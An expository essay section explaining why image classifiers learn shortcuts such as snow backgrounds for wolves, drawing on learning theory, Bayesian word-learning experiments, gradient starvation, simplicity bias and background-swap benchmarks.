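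Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why this result doesn't make machine learning pointless. Wolpert's comparison counts every possible labelling of the unseen cases equally, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides each label. No example would then carry any information about the next, so no method could learn better than another. Wolpert accepted that some methods do better in practice, but he held that a method has no formal justification until its user shows that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he gave no good reason for the equal weighting, so the burden of proof is his. This seems right, since a result about a world where nothing is learnable can't show that all methods are equally good in ours.

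For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well, however the possible situations are weighted. For example, a learner that prefers shape to snow would fail at sorting photographs by season, and one that prefers snow would fail at sorting animals.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that most standard methods use a model as well as data. The model is the set of rules that the designer allows, and theory can show that a method does about as well as its model permits. In the wolf experiment, the allowed rules were weighted sums of features that carried little information about shape, so the choice of model strongly favoured the snow rule before training began. A larger network can express both rules, and the choice between them then depends on other biases, such as networks' tendency to rely on whatever is easiest to learn.

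### What learning theory promises

The standard guarantee in machine learning, known as "probably approximately correct", is that a learner with enough examples will probably find a rule with a low error rate. The simplest version takes only a few lines to prove.

A designer allows *N* rules, and the learner picks one that fits all *n* training examples. A rule is bad if its true error rate is above some limit *ε*. A bad rule gets one randomly drawn example right with probability less than 1 − *ε*, and all *n* right with probability less than (1 − *ε*)^*n*. There are at most *N* bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is less than *N*(1 − *ε*)^*n*. With 1,000 rules, a limit of 5% and 200 examples, this is about 3.5%. The designer can then be fairly confident that the chosen rule is wrong on at most 5% of cases.

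The proof assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, but it assumes nothing about wolves or snow. The "true error rate" it limits is the error rate on that same distribution. If the training distribution contains only wolves in snow and huskies without it, the snow rule's true error rate is zero. The guarantee therefore holds for the snow rule, but it doesn't limit how often the rule is wrong about huskies in snow.

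Theory offers much less when the later cases come from a different source than the examples. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) review three mathematical theories of generalisation and report that they cover this situation only minimally and give no guarantee in the general case. Any such guarantee would need an assumption about how the new cases differ from the old ones.

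### Too few photographs

A small or biased dataset can lead a learner to the wrong rule, but more examples of the same kind help only when the problem is size. A short calculation shows the difference.

Take *n* photographs, half of wolves and half of huskies, and a property that has nothing to do with the species, such as whether the animal is facing left. Assume that it occurs at random in half of all photographs. It can separate the species perfectly in two ways: every wolf faces left and every husky right, or the reverse. Each has probability (1/2)^*n*, so the probability of a perfect separation is

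2 × (1/2)^*n* = 2^(1−*n*).

With six photographs, the chance that an irrelevant property separates them perfectly is 1 in 32. A photograph has a great many properties, and among 1,000 irrelevant ones, about 31 would separate the six perfectly, each giving the learner a worthless rule that fits the examples. With ten photographs the expected number of such rules falls to about 2, and with 20 it falls to about 0.002, so there would probably be none.

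Allowing for more properties makes little difference. With a million properties, we would expect about two to separate 20 photographs perfectly, but fewer than 0.01 to separate 28, because each extra photograph offsets a doubling in the number of properties. These figures assume that each property occurs in half of the photographs, which is when perfect separation by chance is most likely. A property that occurs in only a tenth of photographs has about a 1 in 700 chance of separating six of them.

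Ruling out properties that match most of the labels by chance takes more examples than ruling out those that match all of them. Of 1,000 irrelevant properties, about 12 will agree with the labels, in one direction or the other, on at least 16 of 20 photographs. A learner could fit the training photographs better by giving these properties a little weight. More data removes these coincidences too. With 100 photographs, the expected number of the 1,000 properties that match at least 80% of the labels is about one millionth.

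Testing on held-back photographs catches these coincidences too. New wolves will face left or right regardless of which way the first few faced, so a rule based on direction will do no better than guessing.

### The wrong photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the 20 photographs in the wolf experiment so that snow separated the wolves from the huskies. If snow had occurred at random in half of all photographs, the probability of such a separation would have been 1 in 524,288. The calculation above doesn't apply when the way people collect the data produces the association, because each new photograph has the same pattern as the old ones.

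The next table compares a chance coincidence with two kinds of biased collection. In the first kind of collection, every wolf is in snow and no husky is. In the second, each photograph has a 5% chance of being a counterexample.

| Photographs | Irrelevant properties out of 1,000 expected to fit perfectly by chance | Probability that snow fits perfectly, no counterexamples possible | Probability that snow fits perfectly, 5% counterexamples |
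|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.002 | 100% | 36% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 100% | 0.6% |

If the collection method never produces a counterexample, a million photographs are no better than 20 for showing which rule is right. This was true of the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues assembled, where an image's source would have matched its label just as well if they had added more images from the same sources.

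Fixing the problem requires changing how people collect the data, for example by randomising the order of the work, as Dietterich advises. If his students had photographed the insects in random order, the bubbles would have matched the classes only by chance, and taking more photographs would have weakened the match.

If 5% of the photographs are counterexamples, collecting more helps. Twenty photographs contain one counterexample on average and 1,000 contain 50, which is ample evidence against a rule based on snow alone. But the photographs are still consistent with a rule that relies on snow and treats the 50 as exceptions, as the Waterbirds network may have done with its few waterbirds on land. A large dataset can therefore contain few examples in which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree.

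### When the background is good evidence

Using the background is sometimes right. Suppose a population has equal numbers of wolves and huskies, some of them hard to tell apart. A husky-like shape occurs in 80% of huskies and 20% of wolves, so it favours "husky" by 4 to 1. Snow is behind 90% of the wolves and 10% of the huskies, so it favours "wolf" by 9 to 1. Assume that shape and snow are independent within each species.

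A photograph shows a husky-like animal in snow. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, the odds that it is a wolf are the prior odds multiplied by the two ratios:

1 × (1/4) × 9 = 9/4, or a probability of 9/13 ≈ 69%.

Counting animals gives the same answer. Of 1,000 wolves, 200 look like huskies, and 180 of those are in snow. Of 1,000 huskies, 800 look like huskies, and 80 of those are in snow. So 180 of the 260 husky-like animals in snow are wolves, and "wolf" is the best guess.

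In this population, judging by shape alone is right 80% of the time and judging by snow alone is right 90% of the time. Using both is no more accurate than using snow alone, because the snow evidence (9 to 1) outweighs the shape evidence (4 to 1) whenever they conflict. Shape changes only how confident the guess should be. The most accurate classifier possible with these two features therefore gives the same labels as the snow rule and mislabels every husky in snow.

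Now suppose the classifier is used in a place where snow is equally common behind both animals, so the ratio for snow is 1 instead of 9. The odds that a husky-like animal in snow is a wolf become 1/4, a probability of 20%. Judging by shape is still right 80% of the time, but judging by snow is now right only 50% of the time. A classifier that still gives 69% is calculating correctly but using the old ratio.

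The classifier wrongly relies on the association between snow and wolves continuing. We can estimate from the training photographs how strong the association was, but they contain no evidence about whether it will last. That depends on why the association existed, which people can often find out by asking who took the photographs and where.

The disagreement over pen marks on skin lesions depends on the same point. The ink is evidence of cancer only while doctors reserve it for lesions that worry them. If a clinic began marking every lesion before photographing it, the ink would no longer be evidence of cancer, and a system that still responded to it would report too many cancers.

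The wolf experiment is a harder case because snow and shape both separate its 20 training photographs perfectly. Both ratios are therefore infinite when estimated from those photographs, and Bayes' rule gives no answer for a husky in snow unless the learner has other information about which feature to trust.

### How people learn a word from three examples

People face the same difficulty when they learn a word, and they usually manage with very few examples. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) imagine a child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog". The word could refer to Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things or "all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse". Two- and three-year-olds still do remarkably well at working out what such words mean.

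Part of the explanation in Xu and Tenenbaum's account is what they call the size principle. Suppose a word refers to some set of objects, *h*, and a speaker picks examples from that set at random. Each object in the set then has a probability of 1/size(*h*) of being picked, so the probability of a particular series of *n* examples is

P(examples | *h*) = (1/size(*h*))^*n*,

or zero if any of the examples lies outside the set. Small sets make the examples more probable than large ones do, and the difference grows exponentially with the number of examples.

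A child might hear "wolf" used for three wolves in snow. The word could mean wolves, or it could mean any animal in snow. If it meant any animal in snow, the three examples would probably include something else, such as a fox or a reindeer. If there are ten times as many animals in snow as there are wolves, each example favours "wolves" by 10 to 1, and all three together favour it by 1,000 to 1.

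The size principle isn't enough to pick out the right meaning, however. "Wolves in snow" is a smaller set than "wolves" and also fits all three examples. If half of all wolves are in snow, the examples favour this narrower meaning by 8 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner starts by giving every possible set the same probability, its best hypothesis will always be the set containing exactly the examples it has seen. To learn anything more general, people must already expect some meanings more than others. Expecting nouns to name kinds of animal, and not kinds of animal in particular weather, would be enough to outweigh the 8 to 1 advantage.

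Children seem to have such expectations early on. According to research that Xu and Tenenbaum cite, two-year-olds extend a new word to objects of the same shape more readily than to objects of the same texture, size or colour. Ilievski and colleagues likewise argue that people can learn from little data because they have common-sense knowledge, acquired through evolution or experience, about how the physical world works and how people behave. They add that people use causes, while statistical systems rely on correlations. Someone who knows that snow doesn't turn a dog into a wolf has a reason to ignore the snow, and labelled photographs alone could not provide that reason.

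### Testing the size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum tested their account on 22 university students and, in a version with toys, on 36 children aged three and four. After meeting a puppet who spoke another language, each participant learned new words such as "fep" from one or three examples. The adults then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs, and the experimenter asked the children about ten toys, one at a time. The table uses dogs as its example, but the percentages are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

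| Examples of the word | Adults: extended to other dogs | Adults: extended to other animals | Children: extended to other dogs | Children: extended to other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of the same breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

When adults heard one Dalmatian called a "fep", they usually took the word to cover other dogs. When they heard three Dalmatians called "feps", they usually didn't, even though the two extra examples fit every meaning that the first allowed. A learner that only tracks how often a word and a feature occur together can't make this distinction, because in both cases "fep" always occurs with both dog features and Dalmatian features. Hearing the word more often doesn't explain the result either, since in this version of the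 children's experiment the experimenter named the single example three times.

The size principle depends on how someone chose the examples. If a speaker picks them because they are wolves, the absence of foxes is evidence that the word excludes them. If someone photographs whatever turns up in a snowy valley and an expert labels the animals afterwards, the photographs are not a random sample of the things the word refers to. Every meaning that fits the labels then makes them equally probable, so the 1,000 to 1 advantage that three examples gave "wolves" disappears.

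People appear to take into account how examples were chosen. *Sampling assumptions*, part of an online text on modelling how people think, describes another experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which everyone saw the same three blue circles labelled "wugs". In one condition a teacher who knew the word chose all three, while in the other the teacher chose the first and the learner chose the rest. People generalised the word differently in the two conditions.

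The wolf classifier could not use this kind of evidence. Training a logistic regression penalises only wrong or unconfident labels and does not favour a rule for applying to fewer animals, so the suspicious absence of foxes and reindeer from the "wolf" examples would make no difference.

Psychologists disagree about whether people calculate in this way. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) contrast the view of word learning as rational inference with a "mechanistic" view, in which it results from attention and memory. Xu and Tenenbaum's results are compatible with both, because their theory describes which conclusions people should reach but doesn't specify the mental process that produces them. It is also unclear how far the results apply to choosing between two categories, such as wolf and husky. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sample size, number of categories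 and sampling assumptions* that the leading models of categorisation and of generalisation make different predictions, even though the two problems are closely related.

### People overgeneralise too

Toddlers often call cats, cows and other four-legged animals "dog" for a while, which psychologists call overextension. The child may be applying the word on the basis of a feature that dogs share with many other animals, which would resemble the snow rule, or may have no word for a cow and be using the closest one available. Asking the child to point to the dog when a cow is also in view is a better test of what the child thinks the word means than listening to what the child says.

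In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment, the older children extended a word from one example to the wider class 17% of the time, compared with 9% for adults. This isn't clearly an error, because a single dog is consistent with "fep" meaning "animal". The children stopped extending the word this widely when they saw three similar examples.

Adults make a more serious version of the mistake when they stereotype, which Ilievski and colleagues give as an example of human overgeneralisation. Reasoning well about sample size does little to prevent this if the sample is biased. Someone who knows a group of people mainly from crime reports may see hundreds of consistent examples and become very confident. As with wolves in snow, more reports from the same source will only strengthen the conclusion, because they seldom mention peaceful members of the group.

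## Why does training favour the snow over the animal?

Snow and shape both fit the wolf photographs perfectly, so the labels can't explain the preference for snow. Much of it comes from gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Even a logistic regression with two features shows the effect.

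A simplified classifier represents each photograph with two numbers. The snow number is +*a* if there is snow and −*a* if there isn't. The shape number is +*b* for a wolf's shape and −*b* for a husky's. The sizes *a* and *b* measure how strongly each property shows up in the data the classifier receives. A white foreground, for example, changes far more pixels than the shape of a muzzle does. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the two numbers. Both weights start at zero, and a positive score means "wolf".

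Count a wolf as +1 and a husky as −1. Each step then changes the weights in proportion to the average, over the training photographs, of

(probability given to the wrong label) × (label) × (features).

For a wolf in snow, label times features is (*a*, *b*). For a husky without snow it is −1 × (−*a*, −*b*), which is also (*a*, *b*). Every photograph therefore pulls the weights in the same direction, and after any number of steps they equal *k*(*a*, *b*) for some positive number *k*. A husky in snow has the features (*a*, −*b*), so its score is

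*s* = *ka*² − *kb*².

The evidence for "wolf" is proportional to *a*² and the evidence for "husky" to *b*², where *a* is the size of the snow feature and *b* the size of the animal feature. The sizes are squared because training gives a larger feature a larger weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by the feature's size. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the snow outweighs the animal by 9 to 1.

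More training doesn't change this ratio and only increases the model's confidence. When the model assigns 99% probability to the correct labels for its training photographs, it assigns 97.5% probability to "wolf" for a husky in snow.

Real features don't have a single size, but Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measured something close to it on Colored MNIST, a test made by colouring pictures of handwritten digits. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and in their version 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high ones are green. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the pixels and digit class for 16.6%. Most of the class figure is also due to colour, and the digits' shapes add very little. If the two classes had identical shapes and differed only in how often they were red or green, class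 would still account for about 0.8² × 25.4% = 16.3%.

### Adding a few huskies in snow

Now suppose 5% of the photographs are counterexamples, half of them huskies in snow and half wolves without it. At the first step the model gives every label a probability of one half, so every photograph counts equally in the update. The counterexamples partly offset the other photographs' effect on the snow weight, which grows in proportion to 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7, while the shape weight grows in proportion to 1. For a husky in snow, the snow then contributes 2.7 × 3 = 8.1 towards "wolf" and the shape contributes 1 towards "husky".

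The first step would favour snow even if snow were a much less reliable predictor. If snow matches the label in a fraction *p* of the photographs, the evidence for "wolf" is 9(2*p* − 1), which is greater than 1 whenever *p* is above about 56%. The first step can therefore favour a large feature that matches the label slightly more often than chance over a small feature that always matches it.

In this model, longer training corrects the error. As the model classifies the ordinary photographs more confidently, each one changes the weights less, while the counterexamples are still misclassified and each changes them a lot. There are 19 ordinary photographs for each counterexample, so the snow weight stops growing when the model gives the wrong label 19 times as much probability on a counterexample as on an ordinary photograph. With a step size of 0.1, the model gives the correct label 90% probability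 on the ordinary photographs after about a dozen steps. The snow weight peaks after about 50 steps, and the model needs more than 200 to classify a husky in snow correctly.

When the training photographs include counterexamples, the model eventually learns to classify by shape, because a weighted sum of the shape and snow features can fit every photograph only if the shape weight is more than three times the snow weight. Without counterexamples, nothing forces this change, and the snow weight stays at three times the shape weight.

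### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can instead memorise each counterexample by some incidental detail, such as a particular twig, and keep using snow for everything else.

To include this in the model, give every training photograph a private feature of size *c* that is zero in all the others. Logistic regression trained for long enough on data it can fit perfectly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the one that classifies every example correctly by a fixed margin using the smallest weights. With *n* photographs, of which *q* are counterexamples, the ratio of snow evidence to shape evidence on a new husky in snow works out as

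9*c*²(*n* − 2*q*) / (36*q*(*n* − *q*) + *c*²*n*).

A ratio above 1 means the model labels the husky a wolf. Both columns of the table are for training sets with 5% counterexamples, and in every row the model classifies all its training photographs correctly.

| Size of each private feature | Ratio with 20 photographs, 1 counterexample | Ratio with 1,000 photographs, 50 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
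| 0 (no memorising) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Very large | 8.1 | 8.1 |

When memorising is easy, the model ends up with the same 8.1 to 1 preference for snow that it had after the first step, however long it trains. The number of counterexamples matters as well as their share. Fifty exceptions are harder to memorise than one, so a model trained on the larger dataset still gives the right answer at sizes where one trained on the smaller dataset fails.

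Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved a more general result of this kind. They compare the size of the weights needed to fit all the examples without the shortcut with the size needed to fit only the counterexamples. The maximum-margin classifier must rely heavily on the shortcut when the counterexamples need much smaller weights, which they call a "geometric skew", and can rely on it only a little when the two sizes are about equal. The proof assumes a linear classifier and a shortcut with only two possible values. For private features of size 3, fitting the counterexamples takes weights 0.38 times as large as fitting all the examples when there are 20 photographs, and 0.92 times as large when there are 1,000. The 200-step delay in the model without memorising is an example of their other category, a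 "statistical skew", where training would eventually reach the right classifier but does so slowly.

A larger network can do worse on rare groups, possibly because extra capacity makes individual examples easier to tell apart. In a 2020 paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues enlarged networks well past the size needed to fit every training example in two image datasets. Average error fell, but error on the minority groups could rise, even though training gave those groups extra weight. They also analysed a linear model in which this happens because training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples. The results on Waterbirds, one of the two image datasets, are consistent with this explanation.

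### When the simple feature is the worse one

A feature's complexity, as well as its size, affects how easy it is to learn. Some features need only one cut-off to separate the classes, while others need a complicated boundary. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on features that are easy to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed datasets to measure how strong this bias is.

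They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other. In a more complex feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so a classifier needs four cut-offs. They built examples with one simple feature and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. After training a network, they shuffled one kind of feature among the test examples so that it was no longer related to the label.

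Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones left the ranking of the examples unchanged and barely altered their scores. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy once the simple feature was removed, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. Four standard image-recognition networks all learned to read the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone.

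In those tests the simple feature was as reliable as the others, so ignoring the others didn't reduce accuracy on data from the same source. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature right only 95% of the time and left the complex ones, now with seven bands, at 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. A search over learning rates and other settings didn't help. The networks' accuracy on their own training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. This is the clearest evidence that the preference isn't just a result of how well the simple feature predicts, because a better rule was available and the networks could learn it.

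*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) studies this trade-off by separating how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", or how easily a network can extract it. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make a model rely too much on the more available feature. The two-feature model is consistent with the finding about linear models if it trains for long enough and can't memorise its training examples.

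Shah and colleagues also proved one version of their result for a network with one hidden layer, in which only the first set of weights is trained. The data have one simple feature, one three-band feature and many noise features. After a fixed number of steps on large batches, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of features. The theorem doesn't cover much longer training.

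Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers use such datasets because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". It is hard to say how many pieces the boundary for "wolf-shaped" would have in a photograph of a wolf, so the claim that snow is simpler rests partly on intuition.

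Grant, Griffiths and Dasgupta (2022) give a different account in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They found that networks prefer some features to others but also tend to classify by overall similarity to their training examples, even where a simple rule on one feature would do. A husky in snow has the background of the training wolves and the body of the training huskies, so both would affect how such a network classifies it. Shah's networks, by contrast, ignored the vehicles.

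Simplicity bias is also a common explanation for why large networks work on new examples. A network with enough capacity to memorise random labels could fit its training examples in many ways that would fail on new ones, and a preference for simple patterns steers it away from most of them. The same preference leads the network to learn a shortcut, such as snow for wolves, when the shortcut is the simplest pattern that fits.

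### How one feature starves another

"Gradient starvation" is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea to features of different strengths in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

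In the two-feature model, training on a photograph changes the weights in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Once snow has made that probability small, the photograph hardly changes any weight, including the one for shape. The model needs a shape weight of 4.6 to be 99% sure of its photographs' labels when trained on shape alone, but only 0.46 when snow is also available.

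Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first would lower the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a two-class problem with two features of unequal strength that are slightly coupled, so that learning one affects the other. The proof assumes that training uses the standard cross-entropy error with a small penalty on large weights, and that the network is so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights. Unlike ordinary networks, such a network can't develop new features during training, so the theorem is only a rough guide to how ordinary networks behave.

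Their experiments use ordinary networks. In the simplest, a network with 500 hidden units separates two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary passed very close to some points. It did not return to a curved boundary when the researchers trained it for longer, changed the optimiser or added several standard forms of regularisation.

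They also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training photographs showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% in the worst group. Adding a penalty on extreme output scores, which should reduce starvation according to their theory, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. Both methods used the same photographs, so the data alone can't explain the low worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. The comparison slightly favours the new method, since it had four extra settings to tune.

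### Does longer training repair a network?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Both are about stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples rather than the whole training set.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) consider examples made of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, which makes the rule hard to learn. The third number is the shortcut, and it matches the label in all but a fraction *λ* of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

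A network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Its weights for the XOR rule also grow from the beginning, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly √*d*, or about 10 when *d* is 100. Soon the network's answers depend entirely on the shortcut. Its growing confidence then shrinks the gradient for the XOR rule, much as in gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples after training on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

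The proof assumes small initial weights, large batches and new examples at every step. It also assumes that counterexamples become rarer as *d* grows (*λ* must shrink faster than 1/log *d*). The original wolf photographs come close to this condition, since they included no counterexamples.

If the share of counterexamples stays fixed, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence on ordinary examples reaches about 1 − *λ*, and can then shrink, as the snow weight did in the logistic regression. In simulations with 100 numbers per example and enough counterexamples, some neurons began to learn the XOR rule after about 500 steps. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron with a starting XOR weight of 0.01, the XOR rule takes about 22 times as long to overtake the shortcut when 0.1% of the examples are counterexamples as when 5% are. That calculation leaves out the interactions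 between neurons, and LaBonte and Muthukumar don't have a proof for the full network.

Li and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by treating training as a game. Each example is a player that can push the network either towards the intended feature or towards the shortcut, and its payoff is the reduction in its own error. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch at random. Under these rules, all the players end up pushing towards the shortcut if each training step uses the whole training set, but towards the intended feature if each step uses a small random batch.

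Li and colleagues make strong assumptions. They assume that every example has exactly one intended feature and one shortcut, and that the network already contains a separate part for each. They also assume that the two strategies are equally strong and that their directions relative to the updates never change. The result for small batches also requires a large number of examples, and it holds only while the amounts of training the two parts have received favour the intended feature. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their random grouping only approximates real batches.

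Their experiment on Colored MNIST is weak evidence for the same conclusion. With a little noise added to the images, training on the whole set at once gave 97.10% accuracy on new images with the same mix of colours, and training in batches of 128 gave 98.06%. A rule based only on colour would score about 90%, so both networks had learned to use much more than colour. In other runs, smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour and noisier images increased it.

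The two proofs are compatible because they assume different starting conditions. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network starts with random weights and has to build a detector for the intended feature while the shortcut suppresses it. In the game, that detector exists from the start, and the proof concerns only which part wins in the long run. Building the detector is the hard part, so the first proof is the better guide to a network trained from scratch when counterexamples are very rare. The second is more relevant to a network that already has the right features. Practitioners can't get a reliable number of steps or a batch size from either proof.

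### Classes with few examples

When a class has only a few photographs, they are more likely to share a background by chance, and the network can then use that background as a shortcut for identifying the class.

In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They trained one network on the full, balanced collection and another on a version with many images of some classes and very few of others. They then compared the two networks' attribution maps for the same test images. The maps agreed closely for common classes and much less for rare ones, which the researchers interpret as greater reliance on shortcuts such as backgrounds.

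This evidence is indirect. The balanced network is only a stand-in for one that relies on the right features, and a network that has seen few examples of a class may produce a different map simply because it recognises the class badly. Moving the objects to new backgrounds would be a more direct test.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm performance on some groups even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because those groups are harder for the network to learn.

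### Not learned, or learned and underweighted?

When a network misclassifies a husky in snow as a wolf, it may have no useful information about the animal's shape, or it may have that information but give it too little weight in the final answer. The difference matters because some remedies, such as retraining only the last layer, can work only in the second case.

Shah's shuffling tests are the best evidence that networks can fail to learn complex features at all. Shuffling those features hardly changed a network's scores, but it should have changed them at least slightly if the network had learned the features and given them a small weight. Gradient starvation explains how this could happen. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate it with a network trained on a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, it makes no more errors from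 which it could learn chess. In their view, the harm comes from failing to learn anything else, rather than from learning the arrows.

Their results on Colored MNIST suggest a less extreme picture. There, colour matches the label 80–90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A rule based only on colour would score 10%, but an ordinarily trained network scored 23.7%, so the digits' shapes probably had some influence. A second network, trained with the penalty on extreme scores, had also learned the colour rule, since both networks scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, where colour was the only clue. But on coloured digits the second network scored about 68%, so it had also learned shape and gave it enough weight to override colour.

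Li and colleagues looked for the two features inside a network trained on Colored MNIST. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer twice, once to recognise the digit class and once to recognise the colour. Three of the 32 neurons feeding into that layer were enough to recognise the digit class, and a different one was enough for the colour. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed share of counterexamples also ended with separate groups of neurons for the shortcut and the XOR rule.

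The neuron count is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which favours small, separate groups of neurons. Retraining the last layer can also make use of information that the network's original training did not produce. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could partly read features such as shape and colour from untrained networks. A better test would compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same design.

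Networks seem to learn the intended feature in some cases and not in others, and the conditions that separate these cases are partly known. The feature tends to go unlearned when there are no counterexamples, or when it is hard to learn and the network can memorise the exceptions. Shah's networks with the 95% reliable feature show that some counterexamples aren't always enough. A network is more likely to have learned the feature when counterexamples are plentiful or when earlier training on other images has taught it to recognise animals. The original wolf classifier used fixed features that contained little information about shape, so reweighting them could not have made it recognise wolves reliably.

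## Do large models trained on far more data still make the mistake?

The wolf classifier learned from 20 photographs, while a modern image model may learn from billions. A collection that large contains huskies in snow and wolves in zoos, so a rule based only on snow no longer fits it. A network that has learned to recognise thousands of kinds of things probably also has useful features for an animal's body before anyone uses it to identify wolves. This may help because, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the shortcut caused harm by suppressing the intended feature before the network had learned it.

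Photographs on the web still show most animals in their usual surroundings. Adding more photographs from the same sources doesn't weaken the association between animal and background, so relying on it still improves a model's average accuracy. For a rarely photographed animal, even a billion pictures may include few or none that show it somewhere unusual.

The measurements partly support both arguments. Larger models make fewer errors than smaller ones in unusual surroundings, but they still make more errors there than in usual surroundings. It is less clear how much of that difference the background causes.

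### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. In one test set, each new background came from another picture of the same class, and in the other it came from a picture of a random class. Cutting and pasting leaves the same flaws in both sets, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures how much the model depends on the background.

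Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points in networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points in those trained only on images from the nine classes. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, since many backgrounds were tried on each object.

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on image collections of different sizes, the largest 16 times the smallest. Accuracy rose with size, but the gap between the two test sets hardly changed. Training on images with random backgrounds, which breaks the association between object and background, almost closed the gap. The earlier calculation about biased collection would predict both results, since the larger collections only added more images of the same kind. However, even the largest had only about 180,000 images, which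 is tiny by current standards.

Better networks tended to have smaller gaps, meaning the background misled them less often, but they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone.

A newer test varies how well the object matches its background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes into 1,137 scenes whose original objects they had removed. They measured how different each pasted object was from the original by comparing the weights that ten image classifiers use for the two classes. All 35 models tested became less accurate as this difference grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and least similar pairs. When shown only the empty scenes, six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

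Some backgrounds had the opposite effect and made distant objects easier to recognise. These were more often scenes with buildings or other signs of people. The pattern also changed when the researchers measured distance by the meanings of the class names, so the result concerns visual similarity as classifiers represent it. The paper is recent, but it mainly tests established designs, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

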